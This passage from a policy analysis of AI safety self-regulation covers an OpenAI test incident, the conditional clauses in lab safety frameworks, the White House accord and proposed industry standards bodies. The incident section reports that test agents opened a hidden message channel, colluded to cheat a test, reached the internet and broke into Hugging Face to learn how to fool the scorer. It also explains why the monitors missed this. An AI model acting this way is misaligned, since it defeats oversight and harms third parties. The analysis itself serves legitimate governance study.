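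Outsiders could complain in each case, but nobody had the authority to decide whether an experimental release counts as a release, or whether a model is too weak to need a report. A report published after the release still helps researchers, but it comes too late to warn people who started using the model the day it was released.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and it had left off many of its public products' safeguards to see the models' full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should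 have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, worked together to cheat on the test and gained access to the internet. No human told them to attack Hugging Face. An analysis by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

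When this happened, OpenAI was testing for dangerous cyber capabilities, as it had promised to do under the White House commitments. Those commitments set no standard for containing a model during the test. Wang and colleagues had ranked OpenAI first overall, and the Future of Life Institute's index, published days before the attack, ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad range of tests. A company can score well on scorecards like these for having a test, but the score may not show whether the company runs the test safely.

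OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised message channel and found cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same channel, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Early in July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed some of the gaps and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not know how significant the agents' messages were. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

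Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later.

OpenAI already had a tool that might have prevented the attack. The company used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs, but had not switched them on for these evaluations. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after learning what to look for, but even a much less effective monitor would have added to the warnings from May and June.

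The incident is weak evidence for a race to the bottom, since nothing published so far shows that OpenAI ignored the warnings because it was racing a competitor. It is better evidence that a company regulating itself may not notice when its own checks fail. OpenAI had no outside inspectors comparable to the peer inspectors at nuclear plants.

OpenAI chose its own corrective steps, some of which delayed its training. It paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It strengthened the isolation of its test systems and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning during training and evaluations of its most capable tool-using models. When the most serious alerts arrive, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes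 that the alarm is false. OpenAI also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would revise its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. These are serious measures, but OpenAI itself judged them sufficient and can relax them.

OpenAI also controlled much of what the public learned. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but did not mention the earlier warnings. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure from within the industry for a fuller explanation, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. It published the report on 26 August.

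That day METR and Redwood published their analysis. They found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer into accepting them. METR praised OpenAI for providing about 1,300 transcripts, calling this an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation. But OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public account of how its staff handled the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI.

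The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, chose the incident for its first thematic brief. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they do. It looked to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity for remedies such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* made no recommendations.

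In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and had neglected corporate liability. Their description is more useful than the panel's for judging self-regulation. The agents' behaviour may have been hard to predict, but by late June OpenAI's own staff had seen some of it happening. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Several state attorneys general have since made inquiries or asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

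### What the pledges changed

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to useful practices that barely existed before 2023. Most leading American developers now publish frameworks describing the dangerous capabilities they test for. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US government's AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Anthropic keeps a public page listing each of its commitments and what it has done about them, which Wang and colleagues recommended as an example to other companies. Companies can also adopt voluntary commitments quickly and easily across borders. The Seoul commitments covered companies from several continents on the day they were announced, whereas the European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law.

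It is harder to say how many of these practices exist because of the pledges. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies outside it. Nobody has made a similar comparison for AI, and there are few outsiders because nearly every large American developer signed a pledge. Wang and colleagues noted that the companies had not made clear what they would have done without the pledges.

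Some of what the companies did clearly had causes other than the White House commitments. Many of those that scored well on marking AI-generated images follow the standards of an industry coalition that began work in 2021, before the commitments. Companies would probably have described their models' capabilities without any pledge, since customers want to know. The Frontier Model Forum is more likely to be a result of the commitments, which asked companies to establish or join a forum for sharing safety practices. Four of the signatories founded it the month the commitments were announced.

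The Seoul deadline provides the strongest evidence that voluntary commitments affected what companies did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. The commitment probably made them publish sooner, and perhaps made them publish at all. It cannot explain the frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, and may not explain Google's, which was published a few days before the Seoul summit. A definite task with a date seems to have changed more than the White House's broad undertakings did, which supports Wang and colleagues' advice to make commitments precise.

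A company can publish a framework that does not work. UNRIC's *AI explained*, which summarises another report by the UN panel, noted that people rarely test whether frameworks for governing AI work and that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves. The deadline carried no penalty and had little effect on the least willing signatories. Mistral made the same promise at Seoul as Meta and Microsoft, and more than two years later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it an F for safety frameworks.

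## Do voluntary commitments hold when a competitor moves ahead?

When Mistral ignored its Seoul deadline, the companies that had met theirs lost very little. Commitments are harder to keep when a rival releases a more capable model with fewer precautions, because a careful company may then lose customers by keeping its word. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written conditional commitments for this situation, which bind a company fully only while its competitors take similar care.

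### How the safety frameworks changed

A safety commitment can be more effective if it depends on what rivals do. In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, some developers start safely and then copy whatever their rival did last, which gives the rival a reason to stay careful. This works only if the rival can foresee the response, would suffer from it, and could get the other developer to return to safe practice by behaving better. A condition that merely lets a company lower its standards spares it the disadvantage of being the last careful firm, but gives the rival no such reason to stay careful.

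The safety frameworks have moved towards conditions that only loosen. The table sets earlier and later wording side by side.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: deploy only models whose risk after safeguards is "medium" or below, and develop further only those at "high" or below | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
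| Google DeepMind | May 2024: "put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protections, if safeguards are not ready in time | February 2025: adopting the protections "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Anthropic | September 2023: "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay development if Anthropic's leaders think it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |

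OpenAI attached four requirements to its clause. Before lowering its safeguards, it must confirm that the rival's system has changed the risks, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI explained the last requirement as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. But OpenAI makes these judgements itself, and the last requirement ties its minimum to the least careful competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards rated 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still meet that requirement. If another competitor then releases one rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3.

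OpenAI justified the clause by arguing that a rival's unprotected system raises the danger to everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is a good argument about deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unprotected model, so a second adds little danger. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because every dangerous model is a separate chance for something to go wrong. If one unguarded model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in a year, two models that fail independently have a 19% chance. A company that relaxed its controls over a model that might escape because a rival was reckless would nearly double the risk.

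Google DeepMind argued that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Security against theft is an example, since a thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal an equivalent one from another.

Anthropic had a similar clause before OpenAI did. A footnote in the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause does not require it to seek regulation.

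The 2026 revision went further and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited the lack of government action and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. In return, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

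Chris Painter, METR's policy director, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make things worse is debatable. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, a catastrophe becomes less likely, partly because its rivals then slow down too. But the labs in that model are equally careful. If the most careful lab drops out, a less careful one will build the most powerful systems. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on its being more careful than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's index gives some evidence that it is, since Anthropic received the top score, though not a high one.

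The new condition for a delay also has a practical weakness. If three companies each think a rival is level with them, none of them has to wait. A company that does wait will probably lose its lead, and then it will no longer have to wait.

### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

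The statement asked for the means to impose a speed limit later, without proposing one or calling for an immediate slowdown. That helps explain why so many senior people could sign it, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Some comments published with it were blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

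Schulman also said he had signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can help in the trust version of the worked example, where a firm will be careful if it is confident enough that its rival will be too. Two chief scientists who privately want more time may each assume that the other would exploit a delay. A public statement that both have signed makes that assumption harder to maintain, although neither can commit a company by signing as an employee.

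In September the debate moved to the heads of the companies, when Amodei called for a slowdown. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that talk of a slowdown was escalating by the middle of the month, and that the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI seemed to agree on outside accountability as the place to start. The three companies were discussing a joint standards body, and had begun those talks before Amodei's call. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

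### Why nobody goes first

Companies that want a slower pace give several reasons for not slowing down on their own, and the reasons deserve different amounts of sympathy.

Money is one reason a company may not slow down when a competitor moves ahead. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay those prices are counting on very rapid growth, and an executive who slowed development would disappoint them. A company that loses its funding can no longer pay for the computing power that safety research also needs.

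Another obstacle is that nobody can yet verify a slowdown. A developer can stop releasing models but keep training them in secret, which is the problem Fudenberg and Koh found when firms can hide their progress. The employees said in their statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for a deliberate pace. Competition law is a further obstacle, since companies that agree to hold back products may look like a cartel. A government can authorise such an agreement or impose the delay itself, so even a company that wants to slow down has reason to ask for its help.

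Politicians find competition with China and other countries the most persuasive reason not to slow down. At the White House on 29 September, Amodei told reporters that companies needed to cooperate to "win (the AI race) and win safely", Duball reported. Winning at a slower pace is difficult unless the American lead is large or the other side also slows down.

For these reasons, a long pause by one company would hurt that company and might achieve nothing, but a company can still take smaller steps alone. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks without waiting for its competitors, and it is still one of the leading developers. A company can also easily promise to slow down if everyone else does, because that condition may never be met. The promise would be more convincing if the company named the rivals that have to join, explained how each would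 verify the others' conduct, and let inspectors in before the agreement started.

The evidence that haste affected safety at OpenAI has grown stronger since the company published its own account of the Hugging Face attack. On the day of the White House meeting, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Smith's argument would predict this push for speed, though the push doesn't prove that a particular rival prompted it.

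### The White House accord, clause by clause

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the accord of 29 September, followed warnings from technology executives that the industry should slow down or risk losing control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", and that same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

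Six company leaders signed the document alongside Trump: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai. Microsoft, where Brad Smith is president, did not sign, and neither did any foreign developer. The text is about one page long, and the signatures are on a second page.

It opens by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to the opposite of a floor in Smith's sense, because it starts from each company's responsibility for itself and not from a standard they all share. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then establish four layers of control:

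1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
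3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The executives also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. According to the final paragraph, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but the companies are committed to them whether or not the law requires it.

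These provisions use the word "should", which some news reports changed to "must". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) kept "should" when summarising the layers. The declaration of commitment at the end is firmer but gives no date for compliance, so a company that has done nothing yet can still say it intends to comply.

The clause on hacking is the most specific. Mascellino linked it to disclosures by three of the signatories. One of the three, Anthropic, had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment.

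The accord does not define safe performance, so the auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as the company intended. A developer with undemanding controls could get a good report if those controls worked perfectly. Each company also chooses its own auditor. American public companies likewise pay the firms that audit their accounts, but the law sets the accounting rules, requires the results to be published, and puts the auditors under federal supervision. None of these protections applies to an audit under the accord.

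The companies also have no duty to tell the public what the auditors find. The signatories expected the four layers to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own directors. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who displeased him. Since 2024, OpenAI has had a board safety committee with the power to delay releases, but it did not prevent the Hugging Face attack.

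The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development and no level of danger at which a company should stop. Unlike the conditional clauses in the safety frameworks, it does not cover what a signatory may do if another ignores it. A company that broke its commitments would face no fine or suspension, and Duball noted that officials announced no enforcement mechanism.

### How people judged it

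Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He argued for leaving the job to them because frontier models are very complex and outsiders would find them hard to get into. This argument has some merit, since nuclear operators inspect one another for much the same reason. Trump expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with anyone who used the models for harm. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which could act against the companies themselves.

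David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. If Huang is right, then Smith's first premise is wrong, because a careful company would not lose business to a careless one. But then it would be unclear why six competitors needed a joint document to do what was already in their interest.

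The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation. In its *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but thought other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

Two of the men who signed it were more cautious than Trump and Sacks. Zuckerberg said that it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do" and that "this is a start". Amodei also called it a start, and said that how to address the risks was still under discussion. Both remarks leave open whether the next step would be a law. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was discouraging about the prospects for a law, saying that technological change had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete and that consensus in Congress was elusive.

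Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the whole approach. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead to unsafe decisions could reduce the harm, and pointed out that the public bears the consequences of those decisions. This is the objection in the outsiders version of the worked example, that even a promise all six companies keep will protect the public only as far as the companies' own interests require, since they wrote it. Other critics thought the accord missed the main issue. Hiscott and Hendrycks described the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

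### What the signatories have done since

On the day he signed, Trump talked of naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and someone to oversee the accord. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows how audits of public companies work. But the group would need a statute, not just a presidential announcement, to have the power to fine a company for breaking a voluntary accord.

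Four of the six signatories of the American accord (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia) have signed another set of voluntary commitments within about two months, the Dumfries House Principles, which Microsoft also signed. These ten commitments to "responsible development" grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, they were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on British and American relations.

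They have not visibly slowed down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagship models in November.

Even if developers agreed to slow down, somebody would have to measure their pace. The obvious method is to measure the computing power used in training, because chips are expensive and hard to hide. But developers can also improve models through better algorithms, so an agreement would also have to measure what models can do, which is harder to check from outside. Inspectors would need access to models before release, including models that a company has no plans to sell.

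### Does the accord change a company's incentives?

In the race version of the worked example, only an expected penalty above 2 makes firms careful, and the accord's formal penalty is zero. A company that ignored the accord might be embarrassed, and six chief executives who meet regularly could put pressure on one another. But embarrassment depends on somebody finding out, and the audit reports stay inside each company.

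The same secrecy makes the accord much less useful in the trust version, where firms mainly need confidence in one another. An audit can provide that confidence only if the rival learns the result. Under the accord, OpenAI's auditor reports to OpenAI's directors, so Anthropic doesn't learn what the audit found.

Consumer protection and negligence law may give the promise a little legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent might also ask why the developer skipped checks that its own leader had described in writing as critical to a safe future. The promise's use of "should" and lack of a deadline would make either case difficult, but company lawyers will probably take the risk seriously, and some boards may strengthen their controls in response.

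As it stands, the accord mostly states an intention. It may improve how the signatories manage their own risks, which is worthwhile after a summer in which OpenAI's staff saw warnings and testing continued, but it does not change what a company gains by moving faster than its rivals. The easiest improvement would be for the executives to show one another their audit results at the regular meetings, as the heads of nuclear utilities see each other's grades. That could be enough if the companies are in the trust version, where each would rather be careful as long as the others are. If they are in the race version, someone outside the group would need the power to impose a penalty.

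## Could an industry standards body enforce a common minimum?

The White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor and keep the results private. An industry standards body could instead put every member through the same tests and punish those that failed. Most American plans for such a body copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a public regulator.

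### Where FINRA's power comes from

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). About 3,300 firms fund it through membership fees. Its staff examine each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the industry.

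Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. The law also puts FINRA under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve FINRA's rules and hears appeals from the firms FINRA punishes. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot put a company out of business without that review.

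FINRA's predecessor started in 1939 as a voluntary association, and Congress did not require brokers to join until 1983. Even while membership was voluntary, Congress allowed the association's members to deny wholesale discounts to brokers who stayed out, which made staying out expensive. Without that permission, competitors who agreed to treat outsiders worse would have risked prosecution for an illegal boycott.

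Members of a purely voluntary body can escape any penalty by resigning, so the body cannot impose a penalty larger than the value of membership. In the race version of the worked example, a firm gains 2 by going fast. If a safety seal adds only 1 to its profit, the firm will give up the seal. FINRA does not have this problem, because a stockbroker who gave up membership would lose the whole business.

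Even with these powers, FINRA has often been weak. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty at the time, but all its fines in 2023 totaled only about $90 million. JPMorgan Chase, whose brokerage arm is a member, earned more than that on an average day. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. Kahn also reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it gave the label to none, while a consultancy that advises securities litigators found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it.

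FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his Ponzi scheme, which collapsed in 2008. The SEC missed it too, despite repeated tips. Compulsory membership and a public supervisor therefore do not guarantee good policing, though FINRA seems unlikely to have done better without them.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body of this kind for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to create it as a federally overseen partnership or self-regulatory organisation. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

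The plan would work in stages:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that passes the thresholds counts as frontier-class, and its developer as a frontier lab.
2. Frontier labs voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards.
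3. Once the tests have proved effective, passing them becomes a condition of deploying a frontier model in the US market.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

Hassabis expected the body to update its tests about once a quarter. It would consult the labs on them at first, but later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. Smaller developers whose models fell below the thresholds would be exempt.

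Only the third stage would create a legal floor, and the first two would rely on promises. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests had proved effective, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety non-profit LawZero, told reporters that he saw the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise roadmap to a mandatory one. Asking for a roadmap is reasonable, since stockbrokers spent 44 years in the voluntary stage. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

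Hassabis's main rivals wanted government to play a larger part. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model from its first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Both men still praised or accommodated Hassabis's plan, as did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Trump's adviser David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought the plan better than direct government regulation.

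### Who pays, and who decides what counts as safe

Nine days after Hassabis published his plan, three current or former AI policy specialists examined it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They thought that a body under the SEC could be a reasonable solution, but that its success would depend on details Hassabis had left open.

The article's first concern was that industry funding could bias a standards body. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the credit-rating agencies that graded their investments, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. FINRA tries to limit its members' influence by giving public governors a majority on its board, but governors who count as public may still have ties to the industry. The article therefore recommended splitting the work into three parts with separate funding. The first would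 define "safe" and "tested", using only money from neutral sources. The second would provide shared testing equipment, funded by AI companies, possibly through an existing engineering group such as MLCommons. The third would carry out the evaluations.

This is a better safeguard than a few independent board seats because it gives a company that pays for computers less influence over the pass mark. It would also be harder to set up, because it needs money from a neutral source, and a Congress that has not passed a frontier AI law may not vote to provide it.

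The article raised two other difficulties that stockbroking does not have. The first is security. An AI tester might find that a model can break into power stations, whereas FINRA's examiners do not discover national secrets. A body with access to every lab's unreleased models would also be a very attractive target for spies. The second is that how to measure AI models is unsettled, and measurement becomes harder when a model changes after its test.

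A standards body would also need access to the models. Outside testers currently get access when a model's developer agrees, under a confidentiality agreement that covers one release at a time. A body that relied on such permission could be refused access to the models it was most worried about.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a few weeks the federal government seemed likely to adopt something like Hassabis's plan. Bloomberg reported in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and the SEC would have overseen the new body, Kahn reported. Unlike most federal agencies, the SEC already has explicit authority to supervise self-regulatory organisations. But that authority covers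 securities, so requiring AI developers to join would probably still take a new law.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a call to President Trump in the week of 17 August, according to a Politico story summarised in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). By then the White House was weighing two options, a body like FINRA and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one the Motion Picture Association runs for films. Film ratings have no legal force, but most American cinemas enforce them, and studios need cinemas. For AI, cloud providers and app stores would have to enforce the ratings, and several of the largest belong to companies that also develop models.

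A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

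The fullest description comes from *Report: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push Ahead with an AI Safety Organisation*, a Chinese summary of The Information's article by Li. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The group was discussing candidates for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but had not yet approached all of them.

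| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers | Any lab with a frontier-class model; voluntary at first | Three founders; rules for others undecided |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |
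| Testing | Regular examinations of every firm | Reviews up to 30 days before release | Standards for outside testers; own tests undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Not announced |
| Power over releases | Can stop a firm from trading | Could eventually block a model or coordinate a slowdown | None reported |
| Government role | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight and joint testing | None |

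*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies based the plan on FINRA. As reported, the plan lacks the features that let FINRA enforce its rules, so the authority would be closer to a technical standards committee. It could still be useful. Common incident-reporting rules would let outsiders compare companies, and certified auditors would make the audits in the White House accord more credible, since a company could no longer pick an auditor with no relevant expertise. The authority could also have members share their audit results with one another, which the accord does not require.

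By early December 2026, the three companies had not announced a launch or any enforcement powers. According to Li, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety association, doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation.

### The developers outside

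A common minimum has to cover the developers who would otherwise undercut it. Three of the six signatories of the White House accord are not among the authority's founders. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. According to Li, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had also publicly opposed new rules. Yet both men signed the accord within days of the news about the authority. They may have objected more to letting three competitors define safety than to making safety promises.

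Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, although the authority's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. A developer that is left out avoids some work but has no say in the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

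Foreign developers would be harder to hold to a common minimum. A week after Hassabis's essay, Kahn described the surprise over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis wanted his tests to apply to frontier models from any country, and the US could bring in foreign models by making the tests a legal condition of access to its market. Other countries might then rely on the American results, as many drug regulators rely on those of the US Food and Drug Administration. But Kahn pointed out that a government building a model for its own army does not need American customers, and that model could still endanger people everywhere. Allied governments may also hesitate to accept standards from a body that American companies pay for.

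Open-weight models make the plan harder to enforce. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run or modify the models. A law could forbid American cloud companies to host an open-weight model that had failed its tests, which would stop most ordinary business use. But it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, so testing after publication comes too late. A foreign developer that publishes its weights abroad has little reason to wait 30 days for an American review. A voluntary body has even less influence over such a developer, because the body can offer only a seal that the developer may not want.

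### When safety agreements break competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal almost automatically, including agreements to fix prices or limit sales. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, and would normally judge joint research into testing methods this way. A promise by rivals to hold back their next models for six months looks much more like the agreements that are almost automatically illegal, since customers would have to wait for better products.

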